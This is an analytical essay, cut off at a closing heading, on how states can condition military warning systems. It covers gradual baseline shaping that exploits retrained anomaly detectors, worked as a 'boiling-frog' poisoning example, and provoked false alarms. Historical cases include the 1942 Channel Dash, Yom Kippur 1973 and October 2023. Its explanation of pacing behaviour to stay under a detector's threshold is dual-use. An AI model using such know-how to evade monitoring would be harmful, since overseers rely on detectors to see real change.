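# How adversaries can shape what a warning system treats as normal

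## How a warning system learns what is normal

A warning system is the combination of sensors, analysts and software that a state uses to watch for signs that another state is about to attack it. Most of those signs have to be compared with what is usual. Forty aircraft on an airfield mean little to someone who does not know whether the usual number is ten or fifty. Analysts therefore record what a rival's forces do in ordinary times and look for departures from it, and computer programs now do part of this work. Much of the record comes from the rival's own tests, exercises, satellite manoeuvres and radio emissions, and the rival has some choice about what to show. It might use that choice to make attack preparations look routine, or to set off so many alarms that people stop believing them.

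In May 2024, shortly after Lai Ching-te's inauguration as president of Taiwan, China held a military exercise around the island called Joint Sword-2024A. Taiwan reported significant Chinese air and naval activity, and governments in the region watched for escalation. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the episode as an example of activity that could plausibly be read as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for conflict. No attack followed. Whatever China intended, the exercise added to the record of past activity that analysts could use to judge what was usual around Taiwan, so the next exercise of that size would look a little less unusual.

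### Indicators and the two kinds of warning

An indicator is an observable activity, such as a troop movement or a radio signal, that analysts take as evidence of preparation for an attack. Some of the most useful indicators are mundane. In *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026), NATO Allied Command Transformation points to changes in logistics, infrastructure, supply movement and port activity, which often come before the visible military build-up. Few indicators prove anything alone. A fuel convoy could be supplying an exercise or an invasion, so analysts look for several unusual things happening together.

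Strategic warning is notice, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing an attack. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, for example when sensors detect missiles in flight. Baselines matter most for strategic warning because armed forces prepare for an attack largely by doing things they also do in peacetime, but more often or in a different order. Tactical warning relies more on detecting physical events, although the operators of missile-warning sensors must still tell a test launch from an attack.

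### Baselines, thresholds and retraining

A warning system compares new activity with a baseline, which is a record or model of ordinary activity. The baseline can be an analyst's memory, a chart of weekly flight counts or the internal settings of a program. For a single satellite, ship or unit, analysts use the term "pattern of life" for the regular behaviour they have learned from long observation.

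An anomaly detector is a program that learns a baseline from past data and flags what departs from it. Such programs are attractive for military warning because wars are rare. Nobody has a thousand examples of attack preparations to train a program on, but many states have years of observations in which nothing happened. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, a paper by Han, Wang and colleagues for a 2023 network security symposium, describes two common designs that learn from normal data alone. In one, the program learns to compress each observation and rebuild it. It becomes good at rebuilding common observations but stays bad at rebuilding strange ones, so the size of the error indicates how strange an observation is. In the other, the program learns to predict the next event in a sequence, and an event counts as strange if the program gave it a low probability.

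Both designs produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the size of departure from the baseline at which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections (real attacks or preparations that raise no alarm) but increases false alarms (alarms with no attack behind them), and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires better data or a better model.

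The baseline also goes out of date. New devices, software patches and protocols change what normal traffic looks like in a computer network, and Han and colleagues warn that a detector that isn't updated for such changes will produce many false alarms and missed detections. Armed forces also change as they open bases, replace aircraft and move their training seasons. A detector trained on Russian air activity in 2015 and never retrained would now flag a lot of harmless routine activity, and its users would soon switch it off. So engineers retrain detectors, recomputing the baseline from a stretch of past data called the retraining window. The window usually moves forward with the calendar, adding the latest month and dropping the oldest.

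Retraining keeps an anomaly detector up to date, but a detector of this type may learn real anomalies as normal, because it cannot distinguish them from innocent drift in normal behaviour unless somebody labels the new data. Han and colleagues pick out the few new observations that contribute most to the drift and give them to a human expert, who removes any real anomalies before the detector learns from the rest. This works in a company network, where a technician can usually find out what a strange connection was. An intelligence analyst cannot ask a foreign garrison what it was doing. Often the only reliable label is what happens next, so an exercise that ends peacefully is labelled "normal" even if its planners were rehearsing a war.

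### Two ways to exploit a baseline

Baseline shaping means changing one's own visible behaviour so that a rival's baseline comes to include what would otherwise raise an alarm. A state that wants to mass troops near a border next year might hold larger or more frequent exercises there this year. If the rival's analysts and programs come to treat these exercises as normal, the real build-up will differ less from past activity and may fall below the alarm threshold, resulting in the missed detection the state wants.

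A provoked false alarm is an alarm that an adversary causes on purpose with no attack behind it. The adversary triggers these alarms repeatedly to influence the people who receive them. After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or weakly to the next one, an effect known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. They may also raise the system's threshold to get fewer alarms, which causes it to miss real attacks.

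The same exercise can both wear down the defender and change what the warning system treats as normal. The first time, it sets off an alarm and keeps the defender on alert for a week. It then enters the retraining data as another example of activity that led to nothing.

Both tactics can work through real behaviour in plain view, so the adversary does not have to break into the warning system or forge photographs or radio signals. In the usual picture of an attack on a machine-learning system, by contrast, an intruder slips false records into the training set. Computer scientists use the term data poisoning for any influence on a model's training data that makes the model err later in the attacker's favour. Baseline shaping against a learned detector fits that definition even though every record is true. In its gradual form, called a boiling-frog attack, the attacker proceeds in steps small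 enough that each retraining accepts the last one as normal. Securing the computers, checking the satellite's signature on every image and vetting the staff would not prevent poisoning through real behaviour.

Making increased activity look normal has drawbacks for an adversary. Real exercises use fuel, wear out equipment, and let the defender study the forces taking part. Large preparations also involve activities that few exercises need, and the adversary would have to make those routine too. Activity can also grow for many innocent reasons. A navy that doubles its patrols over two years may have taken delivery of new ships. A defender can't infer the motive from a rising count of patrols alone, so one who treats every upward trend as deception will be wrong most of the time.

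### A detector that doubling does not disturb

A moving baseline can miss a large change. Suppose a detector counts military flights near a border and raises an alarm when this week's count exceeds the mean of the past 52 weeks by more than 30%. For the past year, the count has been exactly 100 every week.

If the number of weekly flights jumps to 200, the detector compares it with a mean of 100 and raises an alarm at once. If flights then stay at 200, each week another 200 enters the mean and a 100 leaves it. After 28 weeks the mean has risen to about 154, which puts 200 right at the alarm threshold. From the following week the detector stops raising alarms, even though there are still 200 flights a week.

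Now let the count grow by 1% a week instead.

| Week of growth | Activity | Mean of past 52 weeks | Level that would raise an alarm | Activity divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 114 | 102 | 132 | 1.12 |
| 26 | 130 | 107 | 139 | 1.21 |
| 52 | 168 | 130 | 169 | 1.29 |
| 70 | 201 | 156 | 203 | 1.29 |

The activity doubles in about 70 weeks and the alarm never sounds. The ratio in the last column explains why. Once growth has filled the whole window, the count from k weeks ago equals the present count divided by 1.01 to the power k, and averaging those 52 values gives a mean that is always the same fraction of the present count. For weekly growth g and a window of N weeks, the ratio of the present count to the mean settles at

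N × g ÷ (1 − (1 + g)^−N)

With g = 0.01 and N = 52, the ratio is 0.52 ÷ 0.404, or about 1.29, just under the alarm threshold of 1.30. It stays there however long the growth continues. The detector measures how fast activity rises relative to the past year, so a steady rate of growth produces the same ratio at 100 flights as at 1,000.

The 1% case deliberately stays only just below the alarm threshold. At 1.1% a week the alarm would sound in week 40. Real counts also vary from week to week, and a rise of little more than 1% above the trend would trigger the alarm in the 1% case. Growth of 0.5% a week leaves more room, with the ratio settling near 1.14, but doubling then takes about 139 weeks. A baseline frozen at 100 would have caught the 1% growth in week 27, but a frozen baseline becomes outdated. No military is known to use a rule this crude, and these numbers don't describe any system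 in service. But a detector that keeps relearning from recent data stays quiet when activity changes slowly enough, and an adversary who controls the activity can also control how fast it changes.

### Why most alarms are false

Even without an adversary's help, a very good detector of rare events will mostly be wrong when it sounds. Take one that catches 99% of attack preparations and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of ordinary days. Suppose that preparations are under way on one day in 10,000. The chance that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

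real share of alarms = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the daily false-alarm rate and p the share of days on which preparations are under way. With d = 0.99, f = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, the result is 0.09. About 9% of alarms are real.

It is easier to see by counting days. In 10,000 days, which is a little over 27 years, there is one day of preparation, and the detector almost certainly catches it. There are also 9,999 ordinary days, and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand turns ten of them into alarms. That makes eleven alarms, one of them real. Perfect detection would barely help, since it was never the bottleneck. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the real share to about half. (Actual preparations run for weeks and would give the detector more than one chance, so the figures illustrate the logic and do not estimate any real risk.)

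An officer who has learned to expect ten false alarms for every real one reasons correctly when he doubts the next one. An adversary can exploit this by provoking false alarms. If the adversary adds one every 30 days in the example, the 10,000 days contain about 333 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 9% to about 0.3%. Each alarm then carries much less information, even though the sensors work as well as before.

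### Learned detectors in strategic warning, 2025 and 2026

Governments are buying and funding such detectors, though public documents describe trials and research more than finished systems. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by an American policy group and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints and that US and British intelligence services had not widely adopted AI tools for warning. It also cited some successes, including a company's reportedly accurate prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a US military program that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The main obstacles it named were the shortage of consistent data on rare events and the difficulty of modelling what individual leaders will decide. AI has advanced quickly since then, but more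 capable models do not by themselves provide more data on rare events such as wars.

The clearest public example of a learned baseline in military warning is SINBAD, NATO's trial of commercial satellite monitoring. The statement of work in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Enhancing NATO's Space-Based Surveillance* (2025) calls for machine-learning alerts wherever "unexpected or unusual activity" occurs. To learn the "life pattern" of an area, the supplier had to hold at least three years of daily images, and preferably more than five. The service had to watch at least 70 sites and 100 airfields and send alerts within six hours of an image showing change. Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025) reported that Planet, an American satellite company, won the contract and described the service as a move to "broad-area anomaly detection". SINBAD covers garrisons, ports,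 airfields and logistics facilities, including some on Russian territory, and NATO Allied Command Transformation says its archive spans more than nine years. Much of that archive inevitably shows what Russian forces chose to do when they knew satellites were overhead. In May 2026 NATO Allied Command Transformation still described SINBAD as a pilot to find out how useful such a service is, rather than a finished operational capability.

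American intelligence is paying for research on how to maintain baselines and on what "normal" means. IARPA, its agency for high-risk research, set out a draft programme in *Commercial Observation for Spatio-temporal Monitoring for Indications of Change (COSMIC)* (2025) to merge images from many satellites with other geographic data into one model of an area, which AI agents could then query. The draft calls for routine updates to baseline information and excludes any fixed model that cannot accept new data. Updates are sensible because buildings go up and sensors change, but they also mean that whatever happens on the ground keeps entering the baseline. The draft requires the system to tell passing events from lasting change, but an adversary who shapes a baseline is trying to make preparations look like lasting change.

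Another IARPA programme, described in *HAYSTAC* (2025), studies the movements of ordinary people and vehicles rather than armies. Teams build a simulated population, insert particular activities into it, and try to find the activities that other teams have inserted. IARPA wants the finished systems to detect 80% of anomalous activity and to generate movements that detectors catch only 10% of the time. A good model of normal movement evidently helps people who want to blend in as much as it helps those trying to detect them.

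Proposals for future systems call for more retraining. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that developers continuously retrain and reweight a family of models, with a person in the loop, and that analysts compare the models' outputs. They observe that present systems tend to be fitted to the last war in their training data, which is a good reason to keep them current. They also list detecting intentionally hidden, poisoned or corrupted data among the critical technical challenges. Accurate observations of staged behaviour are harder to detect than any of these, because checking the data for tampering would find nothing wrong.

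Speed is another worry. The US military's Maven Smart System already fuses sensor data and helps with detection and tracking. RSIS argues that such software can flag an anomaly in seconds, but people still need as long as before to judge what it means. Leaders may then order visible precautions before they understand the anomaly. A state that provokes a false alarm may therefore make its opponent spend resources on a response, as well as tiring it.

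Much of the information needed to judge how vulnerable these systems are is not public. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *RFP-ACT-SACT-25-50 SINBAD Q&A # 1* (2025), a bidder asked whether SINBAD had to meet any standard of precision or recall in detecting change, and NATO answered no. Recall is the share of real events that a detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, which was 9% in the example above. Precision matters because so many places are watched. At the false-alarm rate in that example, 170 separately monitored sites and airfields would produce a false alarm about every six days. NATO told bidders that only the winner would learn which countries or regions it wanted watched. Its tender papers give no alarm threshold or retraining window. This secrecy is itself a protection, because an adversary who does not know the retraining window cannot easily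 pace its behaviour to fit it.

Classified national systems are even more opaque, and there is no publicly known case of an adversary shaping the baseline of a learned detector in nuclear missile warning. The public evidence comes from cases in which people misjudged real exercises and alerts, experiments on civilian detectors, and published accounts of military monitoring. A result from one source does not necessarily hold for the others.

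## German radar jamming in 1942 and the record of false alerts before battles

In the winter of 1941–42 the German battlecruisers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau and the heavy cruiser Prinz Eugen lay in the French port of Brest, where British bombers kept damaging them. Hitler ordered them home. The short route ran up the English Channel and through the Strait of Dover, within range of British coastal radar. The Germans could jam the radar by transmitting noise on its frequencies, but a sudden burst of jamming would itself have warned the British that something was happening. The Germans therefore had to make jamming seem normal before the ships sailed.

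General Wolfgang Martini ran the Luftwaffe's signals service. According to Byford's article *'Executive Fuller!'* in the Royal Air Force's journal, he made the jamming of British radar gradually longer and stronger over two weeks so that operators would get used to it. Some watch officers noticed that the noise was above its usual level and were called "scaremongers" for mentioning it.

The version told in works on deception adds that the operators blamed the weather. According to the US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, the opening of a manual on battlefield deception, the Germans jammed at the same time every day and the British mistook the interference for an atmospheric disturbance. Stephen Roskill's history of the war at sea supports only part of this. According to its chapter on ibiblio, *Coastal Warfare*, jamming began at about 9.20 on the morning of 12 February, and nobody attached much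 significance to it because it had been happening "intermittently for some weeks". The British took notice only when it became continuous an hour later. Roskill doesn't mention the atmosphere, and the operators could have known that the noise was German and still thought it routine.

Accounts also disagree about how long the preparation took. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* gives three days, Byford gives two weeks, and Roskill gives "some weeks". The evidence for the earlier jamming is therefore stronger than the evidence for any daily timetable of it.

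### What else failed on 12 February

British strategic warning had worked. On 2 February the Admiralty predicted that the ships would leave Brest and come up the Channel, and it was nearly right about the size of their escort. The Germans had swept mines at night and in separate sections to hide the route, but the British noticed the sweeping, and bombers dropped 98 new mines in the swept channels. The British still lacked notice that the ships had sailed.

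Three patrols by aircraft with ship-finding radar were supposed to detect the German squadron. Off Brest, one aircraft had to return to base and, by Byford's account, a blown fuse and then a damp sparking plug delayed its replacement, leaving the harbour unwatched for three hours. On the second patrol the radar failed, and nobody sent a replacement or told Vice-Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the commander at Dover. Byford writes that a station commander called the third aircraft home early for fear of fog, but according to the history on ibiblio, that patrol worked normally and the ships never came within range. TracesOfWar's *Why Scharnhorst and Gneisenau escaped* concludes that the first two patrols would very probably have found the squadron as it left if they had been working at full efficiency.

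The British made other mistakes. Commanders who had received no report of a sighting assumed that the ships were still in port and stood their forces down. Bomber Command had already withdrawn 200 of the 300 aircraft it was holding for the operation, without telling the navy. Spitfire pilots flew over the battlecruisers at 10.42 but reported them only after landing at 11.09. The weather was worsening by the time the British attacked, and their piecemeal attacks failed.

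By Roskill's timings, the operators' familiarity with the jamming delayed detection by about one hour, out of roughly twelve that the ships spent at sea undetected. He names the failed air patrols as the main cause. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) puts the ships inside radar coverage from about 8.00, in which case the jamming could account for up to two and three-quarter hours. Even a one-hour delay helped the Germans, whose ships covered 27 nautical miles in that time. Byford thinks that bombers arriving an hour earlier might have caught Scharnhorst lying still after she hit a mine.

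The British had also learned to discount signs other than jamming. German aircraft had been appearing on radar north of Le Havre since 8.25, but operators ignored them because such plots were common. Between 22 January and 10 February the Luftwaffe had flown 450 sorties, more than 20 a day, to rehearse the fighter cover for the breakout. Those flights may have helped make German aircraft over the Channel look normal, although Byford describes them only as a rehearsal.

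One radar still held the ships. A new set on the cliffs above Dover showed something moving north-east at 25 knots, which the British first took for aircraft on air-sea rescue work. Squadron Leader Bill Igoe came on duty later that morning as senior controller at Biggin Hill, an RAF operations centre. He saw that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for an aircraft, but about right for a battlecruiser. He telephoned a warning and sent two Spitfires to look. Martini could make jamming familiar, but the ships had to move fast to get home, and their speed gave them away on a set he had not managed to blind. (The British scientist R. V. Jones later made a general rule of using independent channels against deception.)

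The official Board of Enquiry treated the jamming as a lesser failure. It thought officers might have drawn stronger inferences from the interference that morning, and it criticised Coastal Command for not flying a dawn reconnaissance down the Channel even though two of the night patrols had failed. The only serious damage to the ships came from RAF mines, most of them laid because of the Admiralty's forecast. Scharnhorst hit two and Gneisenau hit one. The jamming was a deliberate case of baseline shaping, but it would probably have achieved little if the patrols had worked.

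### Conditioning as a principle of deception

Writers on deception call Martini's method conditioning. It exploits a weakness the US Army defines: people often fail to detect small changes in indicators, even when those changes add up to a large one over time. The flight counter that failed to flag a doubling had the same weakness, but in 1942 the baseline was in the operators' heads, where no one could inspect it or work out when it would fail.

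Conditioning complements the better-known rule that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already holds than to plant a new one. According to the manual, 110 of 131 historical deception schemes (84%) used a belief the enemy already held. When the enemy holds no useful belief, the deceiver can create one through conditioning, by supplying the experiences that form it.

The British used conditioning too. During 1943 they repeatedly sent small numbers of Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, to Berlin along the same route. Each raid sent people in the cities along the way into shelters and drew German fighters to the capital. On 17 August the real target was Peenemünde, the rocket research centre on the Baltic coast. Eight Mosquitoes flew the familiar route to Berlin, and according to the manual, 203 German fighters followed them there. Of the 597 bombers sent to Peenemünde, 571 attacked the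 target and 40 (6.7%) were lost. A postwar German account claimed that without the diversion the British would have lost another 160 bombers, which would have raised the loss rate to about a third. That figure is a guess, and the manual is careless with numbers elsewhere, including in its treatment of false alerts.

The Peenemünde diversion worked differently from the jamming. The Germans had learned to associate a route with Berlin, and the British exploited their response to it. The earlier alarms had been accurate, since the Mosquitoes really had bombed Berlin. There was no alarm fatigue either, because the German alarm sounded on time and the fighters took off. A defender who measured only whether its alarms sounded would have found nothing wrong.

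Truthful announcements can condition people as well. *Deception*, a talk Davis and Grabo gave to American military planners in April 1972, describes how this happened before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. For years the Soviet Union had announced its major exercises in Eastern Europe, and every time some exercise had taken place where and when it said. That summer it announced another series as cover for moving the invasion forces into position. Many American analysts accepted the announcements and reported the "exercises" in their briefings. Some continued to do so after the invasion, describing exercise scenarios they could only have got from the Soviet press.

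The analysts' reasoning was not foolish. Suppose that an analyst starts with no opinion about such announcements and then sees n of them, all true. A standard result, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the probability that the next one is true as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 true announcements, the rule puts the probability that the next one is true at 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%. But the rule assumes that the next announcement comes from the same process as the others, and a government that has decided to invade has changed the process. More true announcements would have made the analyst more confident without correcting this error. The manual similarly says that an enemy may behave quite differently when much more depends on the outcome, so experience from quieter times may not apply.

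Moscow had for years announced its exercises truthfully for other reasons, and the planners of the 1968 deception could draw on that record. Davis and Grabo do not suggest that Moscow built the record to prepare for 1968, and they call the Soviet deception effort that summer "elementary".

### False alerts in Whaley's data

Selected examples like these cannot show how often such methods work. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, made the largest early attempt to measure this. By 1972 he had analysed 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. According to the introduction to Davis and Grabo's talk, he found that deception was the main cause of surprise, or a significant factor in it, in 82% of the strategic cases and 57% of the tactical ones. He could attribute only four of 61 strategic surprises to secrecy alone, that is, to the attacker's passive security measures.

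He later extended the data to 1973, the year of the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel. In April 1980 *Deception Maxims*, a study sponsored by the CIA, used the extended data to test traditional beliefs about deception, including the belief that crying wolf helps an attacker. The data seemed at first to support this belief. Attackers achieved surprise in 24 of 26 cases with earlier false alerts (92%) and in 132 of 198 cases without them (67%).

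The picture changes once the cases are split by whether the attacker also used other deception.

| Other deception used? | Surprise after earlier false alerts | Surprise without earlier false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| No | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |
| All cases | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |

Within each of the first two rows, false alerts make little difference to how often attackers achieved surprise. Surprise was much more common when attackers used deception (129 of 138 cases, or 93%) than when they did not (27 of 86, or 31%). Deception was also much more common where there had been false alerts (23 of 26 cases, or 88%) than where there had not (115 of 198, or 58%). This largely explains why attackers achieved surprise more often after false alerts.

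A short calculation shows how much of the gap this explains. Suppose that the cases without false alerts had contained the same proportion of deceivers as the cases with them, while keeping their own success rates:

(23 ÷ 26) × (106 ÷ 115) + (3 ÷ 26) × (26 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.85

Their overall rate of surprise would have been 85% instead of 67%. The difference in deception accounts for more than 18 of the roughly 26 percentage points in the raw gap between the two groups, leaving about seven that false alerts might explain.

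Even those seven points could be due to chance. Among the 138 cases with deception, the attacker failed to achieve surprise in only nine, and all nine were in the group without false alerts. If the nine failures had fallen at random among the 138 cases, they would all have landed in that group about 18% of the time. Only three of the cases without deception had false alerts, too few to support any conclusion. The data are compatible with either a modest benefit from false alerts or none.

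How Whaley selected his cases is a bigger problem than how many he had. They are a convenience sample, made up of the battles for which he could find a usable record. Surprise attacks and clever ruses attract historians, while a deception that failed may leave no trace, so the success rate of deception in the sample is probably too high. A researcher who already knows that a defender was surprised is also more likely to look for earlier false alerts. Many of the cases come from the same wars and involve the same armies, so they contain less information than 224 independent cases would.

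The selection also includes only cases that ended in an attack. It leaves out alerts that were not followed by a battle, which make up most of what a warning system produces in peacetime. The data can therefore help show how often attacks preceded by false alerts achieved surprise, but not how likely an attack is after a run of false alerts, which is what a duty officer needs to know.

The US Army's manual misreports the study's figures and greatly overstates the effect of false alerts. It gives 92% as the rate of surprise when attackers combined false alerts with other deception, and 67% when they used deception without false alerts. The correct figures are 100% and 92%. The manual took its percentages from the bottom row of the table, which combines cases with and without deception. A few lines later, it reports that surprise followed in all 23 cases with both false alerts and other deception,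 contradicting its own 92%. A planner relying on the manual would expect false alerts to raise a deception plan's success rate by 25 percentage points, when the data show an increase of eight at most.

*Deception Maxims* also found that false alerts were rarely a planned part of the deception and often arose from ordinary operations. This weakens the historical case for deliberately provoked false alarms, since most of the 26 attackers in that group were not trying to provoke any. Still, an offensive that bad weather postpones twice will alarm the defender twice before it begins, and the defender may be just as sceptical the third time as if the attacker had planned the false alarms.

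## Israel in 1973 and 2023: attacks preceded by exercises

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Hamas attacked it from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Both attacks followed years of exercises that had ended peacefully. Each time, Israeli intelligence saw much of the preparation and found innocent explanations for it. The evidence on these two failures shows what analysts thought individual indicators meant, while battle statistics like Whaley's record only that a defender was surprised.

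### Egyptian exercises and the alert of spring 1973

After the 1967 war, Israel held the Sinai Peninsula, and the Suez Canal separated its army from Egypt's. Israel kept a small force on its bank of the canal and planned to call up reservists if an attack seemed likely, so its defence depended on warning. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, produced the national intelligence estimate.

The Egyptian army held exercises almost every year. In The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the historian Zaki Shalom writes that each exercise made Israelis fear an invasion of Sinai, and each time nothing happened. Egypt also called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in the year before the war. The exercises gave the army practice it needed to cross a defended canal, regardless of how Israel interpreted them. According to *Deception Through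 Perception*, a US Army monograph (Edmondson, 2020), Egypt also used the exercises to find out where Israel would send its forces and how long they would take to arrive.

In April and May 1973, Egyptian preparations and agents' reports pointed to war within weeks. Aman's director, Eli Zeira, thought it unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less sure and put the army on an alert called Blue-White, which lasted until August. Israel moved equipment closer to the fronts, called up some reservists and formed new units ahead of schedule. No attack came. Published figures for the alert's cost range from about $10 million to about $35 million. Some of the money went on things the army wanted anyway, so it is uncertain how much the alert itself cost.

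President Anwar Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he never intended to fight in May and had staged the crisis, and another in August, to make Israel mobilise for nothing. He quoted Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, as saying that two mobilisations at $10 million each had persuaded him that the third crisis was not serious. But Sadat was writing after a successful surprise and had reason to present earlier hesitation as cunning. According to other accounts, Egypt seriously considered attacking in May but postponed. The public evidence does not settle whether Egypt provoked a false alarm that spring or dropped a real plan to attack.

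The alert also gave Zeira's opinion more weight in October, because events had seemed to confirm his earlier prediction that there would be no war. This effect was separate from alarm fatigue.

### What a false alarm costs

A simple calculation shows when mobilising is worth the money. Let C be the cost of mobilising, B the losses it would prevent if an attack came, and p the probability of attack. Mobilising pays on average when

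p > C ÷ B

The war of October 1973 killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers and cost Israel billions of dollars. Suppose that mobilising a few days earlier would have saved $1 billion. If mobilisation cost $10 million, it would have been worthwhile at any probability of attack above 1%, and if it cost $35 million, at any probability above 3.5%. An estimate that war was "unlikely" therefore did not justify failing to mobilise, unless it meant a chance of only one or two in a hundred.

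A defender who mobilises whenever the estimated chance of attack reaches 1% must expect up to 99 false alarms for each real one. An adversary can exploit this by provoking alarms, and ten a year would cost the defender $100 million. Mobilisation also takes people from their jobs and can look like preparation for a first strike. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Dayan resisted a full call-up partly because he did not want Israel to look like the aggressor.

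It is also hard to know afterwards whether an alarm was false. If Sadat did consider attacking in May, the Israeli alert may have helped dissuade him. The record looks the same whether an attack was deterred or never planned, because in both cases the defender mobilised and no attack followed. A defender who counts both as false alarms will undervalue mobilising.

### Tahrir 41 and the October build-up

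Egypt covered its final preparations with another exercise, Tahrir 41 ("Liberation 41"), which began on 1 October and was due to end on 7 October. It gave the army a reason to bring troops, guns and bridging equipment up to the canal. Two days before the attack, Egypt publicly released some of the reservists it had called up. The exercise was undoubtedly cover for an attack whose date Egypt and Syria had already agreed on.

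Aman attributed the Egyptian deployment to the annual exercise. Shalom's account of what American officials asked Israel before the war, and how Israel replied, shows how Aman dealt with other indicators.

| Indicator | Israeli explanation | Did it rest on earlier exercises? |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian forces massing along the canal | Looks threatening, but is an exercise and defensive | Yes |
| Syrian forces massing | Defensive | No |
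| Unscheduled Soviet flights to Egypt and Syria | Purpose unclear | No |
| Sukhoi bombers returning to an airfield north of Damascus | None | No |

Only the first explanation relied on routine, and Israel had no explanation for the last two indicators. A baseline shaped by exercises can make another exercise look harmless, but it doesn't explain Soviet aircraft arriving without notice, so something else kept the estimate low.

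Historians usually point to a fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the conception". According to Shalom, Israel also assumed that its military superiority deterred any rational enemy, that the superpowers opposed a war, that the Arab states were too divided to fight together and that Sadat was weak.

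The strongest evidence that this belief mattered more than conditioning comes from inside Aman. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs in its research division thought that war was certain or highly likely. They had followed the earlier exercises at least as closely as anyone, so if repetition alone had dulled Israeli judgement, they should have been affected too. That day Aman sent ministers and commanders a review that listed many warning indicators but stated, in its fortieth paragraph, that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low". The readers did not learn that most of the specialists disagreed.

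The numbers also suggest that precedent could not justify so much confidence. By the rule of succession used earlier for Soviet announcements, the probability that the next exercise will cover an attack, after n peaceful ones, is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

After five annual exercises without a war, the rule gives a 1 in 7 chance of war, or 14%. Using twenty reserve call-ups instead gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Both figures are above the 3.5% at which the more expensive mobilisation would have been worth its cost. The rule overstates the danger because it starts from an even chance of war, and an analyst who knows that wars are rare would start lower. But a few peaceful autumns are weak evidence, and an analyst needed some other reason to be as sure as Aman was.

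Conditioning still helped Egypt. Tahrir 41 gave people who already thought war unlikely a plausible explanation for the largest and most visible indicator, the Egyptian army massed on the canal. Without the exercise, they would have had to account for a buildup that had no apparent reason. Edmondson also credits the combination of the exercises and Egypt's political messages with concealing the timing of the attack, and thinks the deception worked by exploiting the Israeli belief that Egypt was unwilling and unable to fight.

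The indicators alarmed some US officials, but they asked Israel for an explanation and accepted it, so American intelligence did not provide a second opinion. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said that the Americans "were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". An agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, gave a definite warning in the early hours of 6 October. Israelis expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m., when mobilisation had barely begun.

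An anomaly detector would probably have raised an alarm in October 1973. Israeli reconnaissance photographs of 4 October showed a larger Egyptian force along the canal than Israel had seen there before, so a program that compared counts with those from earlier exercises would have flagged a clear increase. The comparison would not have relied on any theory about which aircraft Sadat needed. But Aman's review already contained the indicators, and the same senior officers would have explained the alarm as they explained those.

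### The SIM-card indicator

Fifty years later, one of the main indicators came from mobile phones. Hamas had acquired Israeli SIM cards because its fighters would need a working network inside Israel. *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) describes how Israel used these cards as a warning system. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had arranged for the cards to be planted. It could not trace a card that was switched off, but it could see immediately when one was switched on. At 9 p.m. on 6 October, nine and a half hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that dozens of the cards had been switched on in Gaza.

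In February 2024, an Israeli television channel reported that 1,000 SIM cards had been activated at the same time. The army and the Shin Bet jointly called this "false and far from what happened", The Jerusalem Post reported, and said there had been dozens of cards, which had also been activated during earlier incidents. A year later, the Shin Bet's summary of its own inquiry put the number at 45. According to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), the cards were activated gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, and the agency dismissed them because a similar number had been activated in the same period of 2022.

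The accounts disagree about earlier activations. Ilnai mentions several that the army and the Shin Bet took for drills, including one at Passover 2022. A Hebrew investigation by Bergman and Robovitch (2026), *In Hindsight, You Understand How Crazy That Moment Was*, puts the number activated at Yom Kippur 2022, in early October, at 100. That would be more than twice the 2023 figure and hard to call "similar". According to Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, intelligence officials noted in the first discussions on the night itself that such activity occurred in Gaza every few weeks.

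The most important disagreement is over what the earlier activations were. After the attack the army found a sequence of emojis on the phones of fighters from the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, which had told them to switch to Israeli cards. Citing Israeli television, JNS's *IDF: Hamas used emojis as code* reported that the army had concluded that Hamas sent the same sequence before two failed large-scale attacks, in September 2022 and April 2023. If so, at least some of the "drills" were attacks that Hamas called off. (Passover also fell in April in 2023, so Ilnai's date and the second of these may refer to the same event.)

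Analysts had treated the earlier activations as evidence that the cards meant little. The army later interpreted them as evidence of the opposite, because the signal had gone out when Hamas was close to attacking. The analysts had mislabelled events that the sensor recorded correctly.

### The night of 6 October

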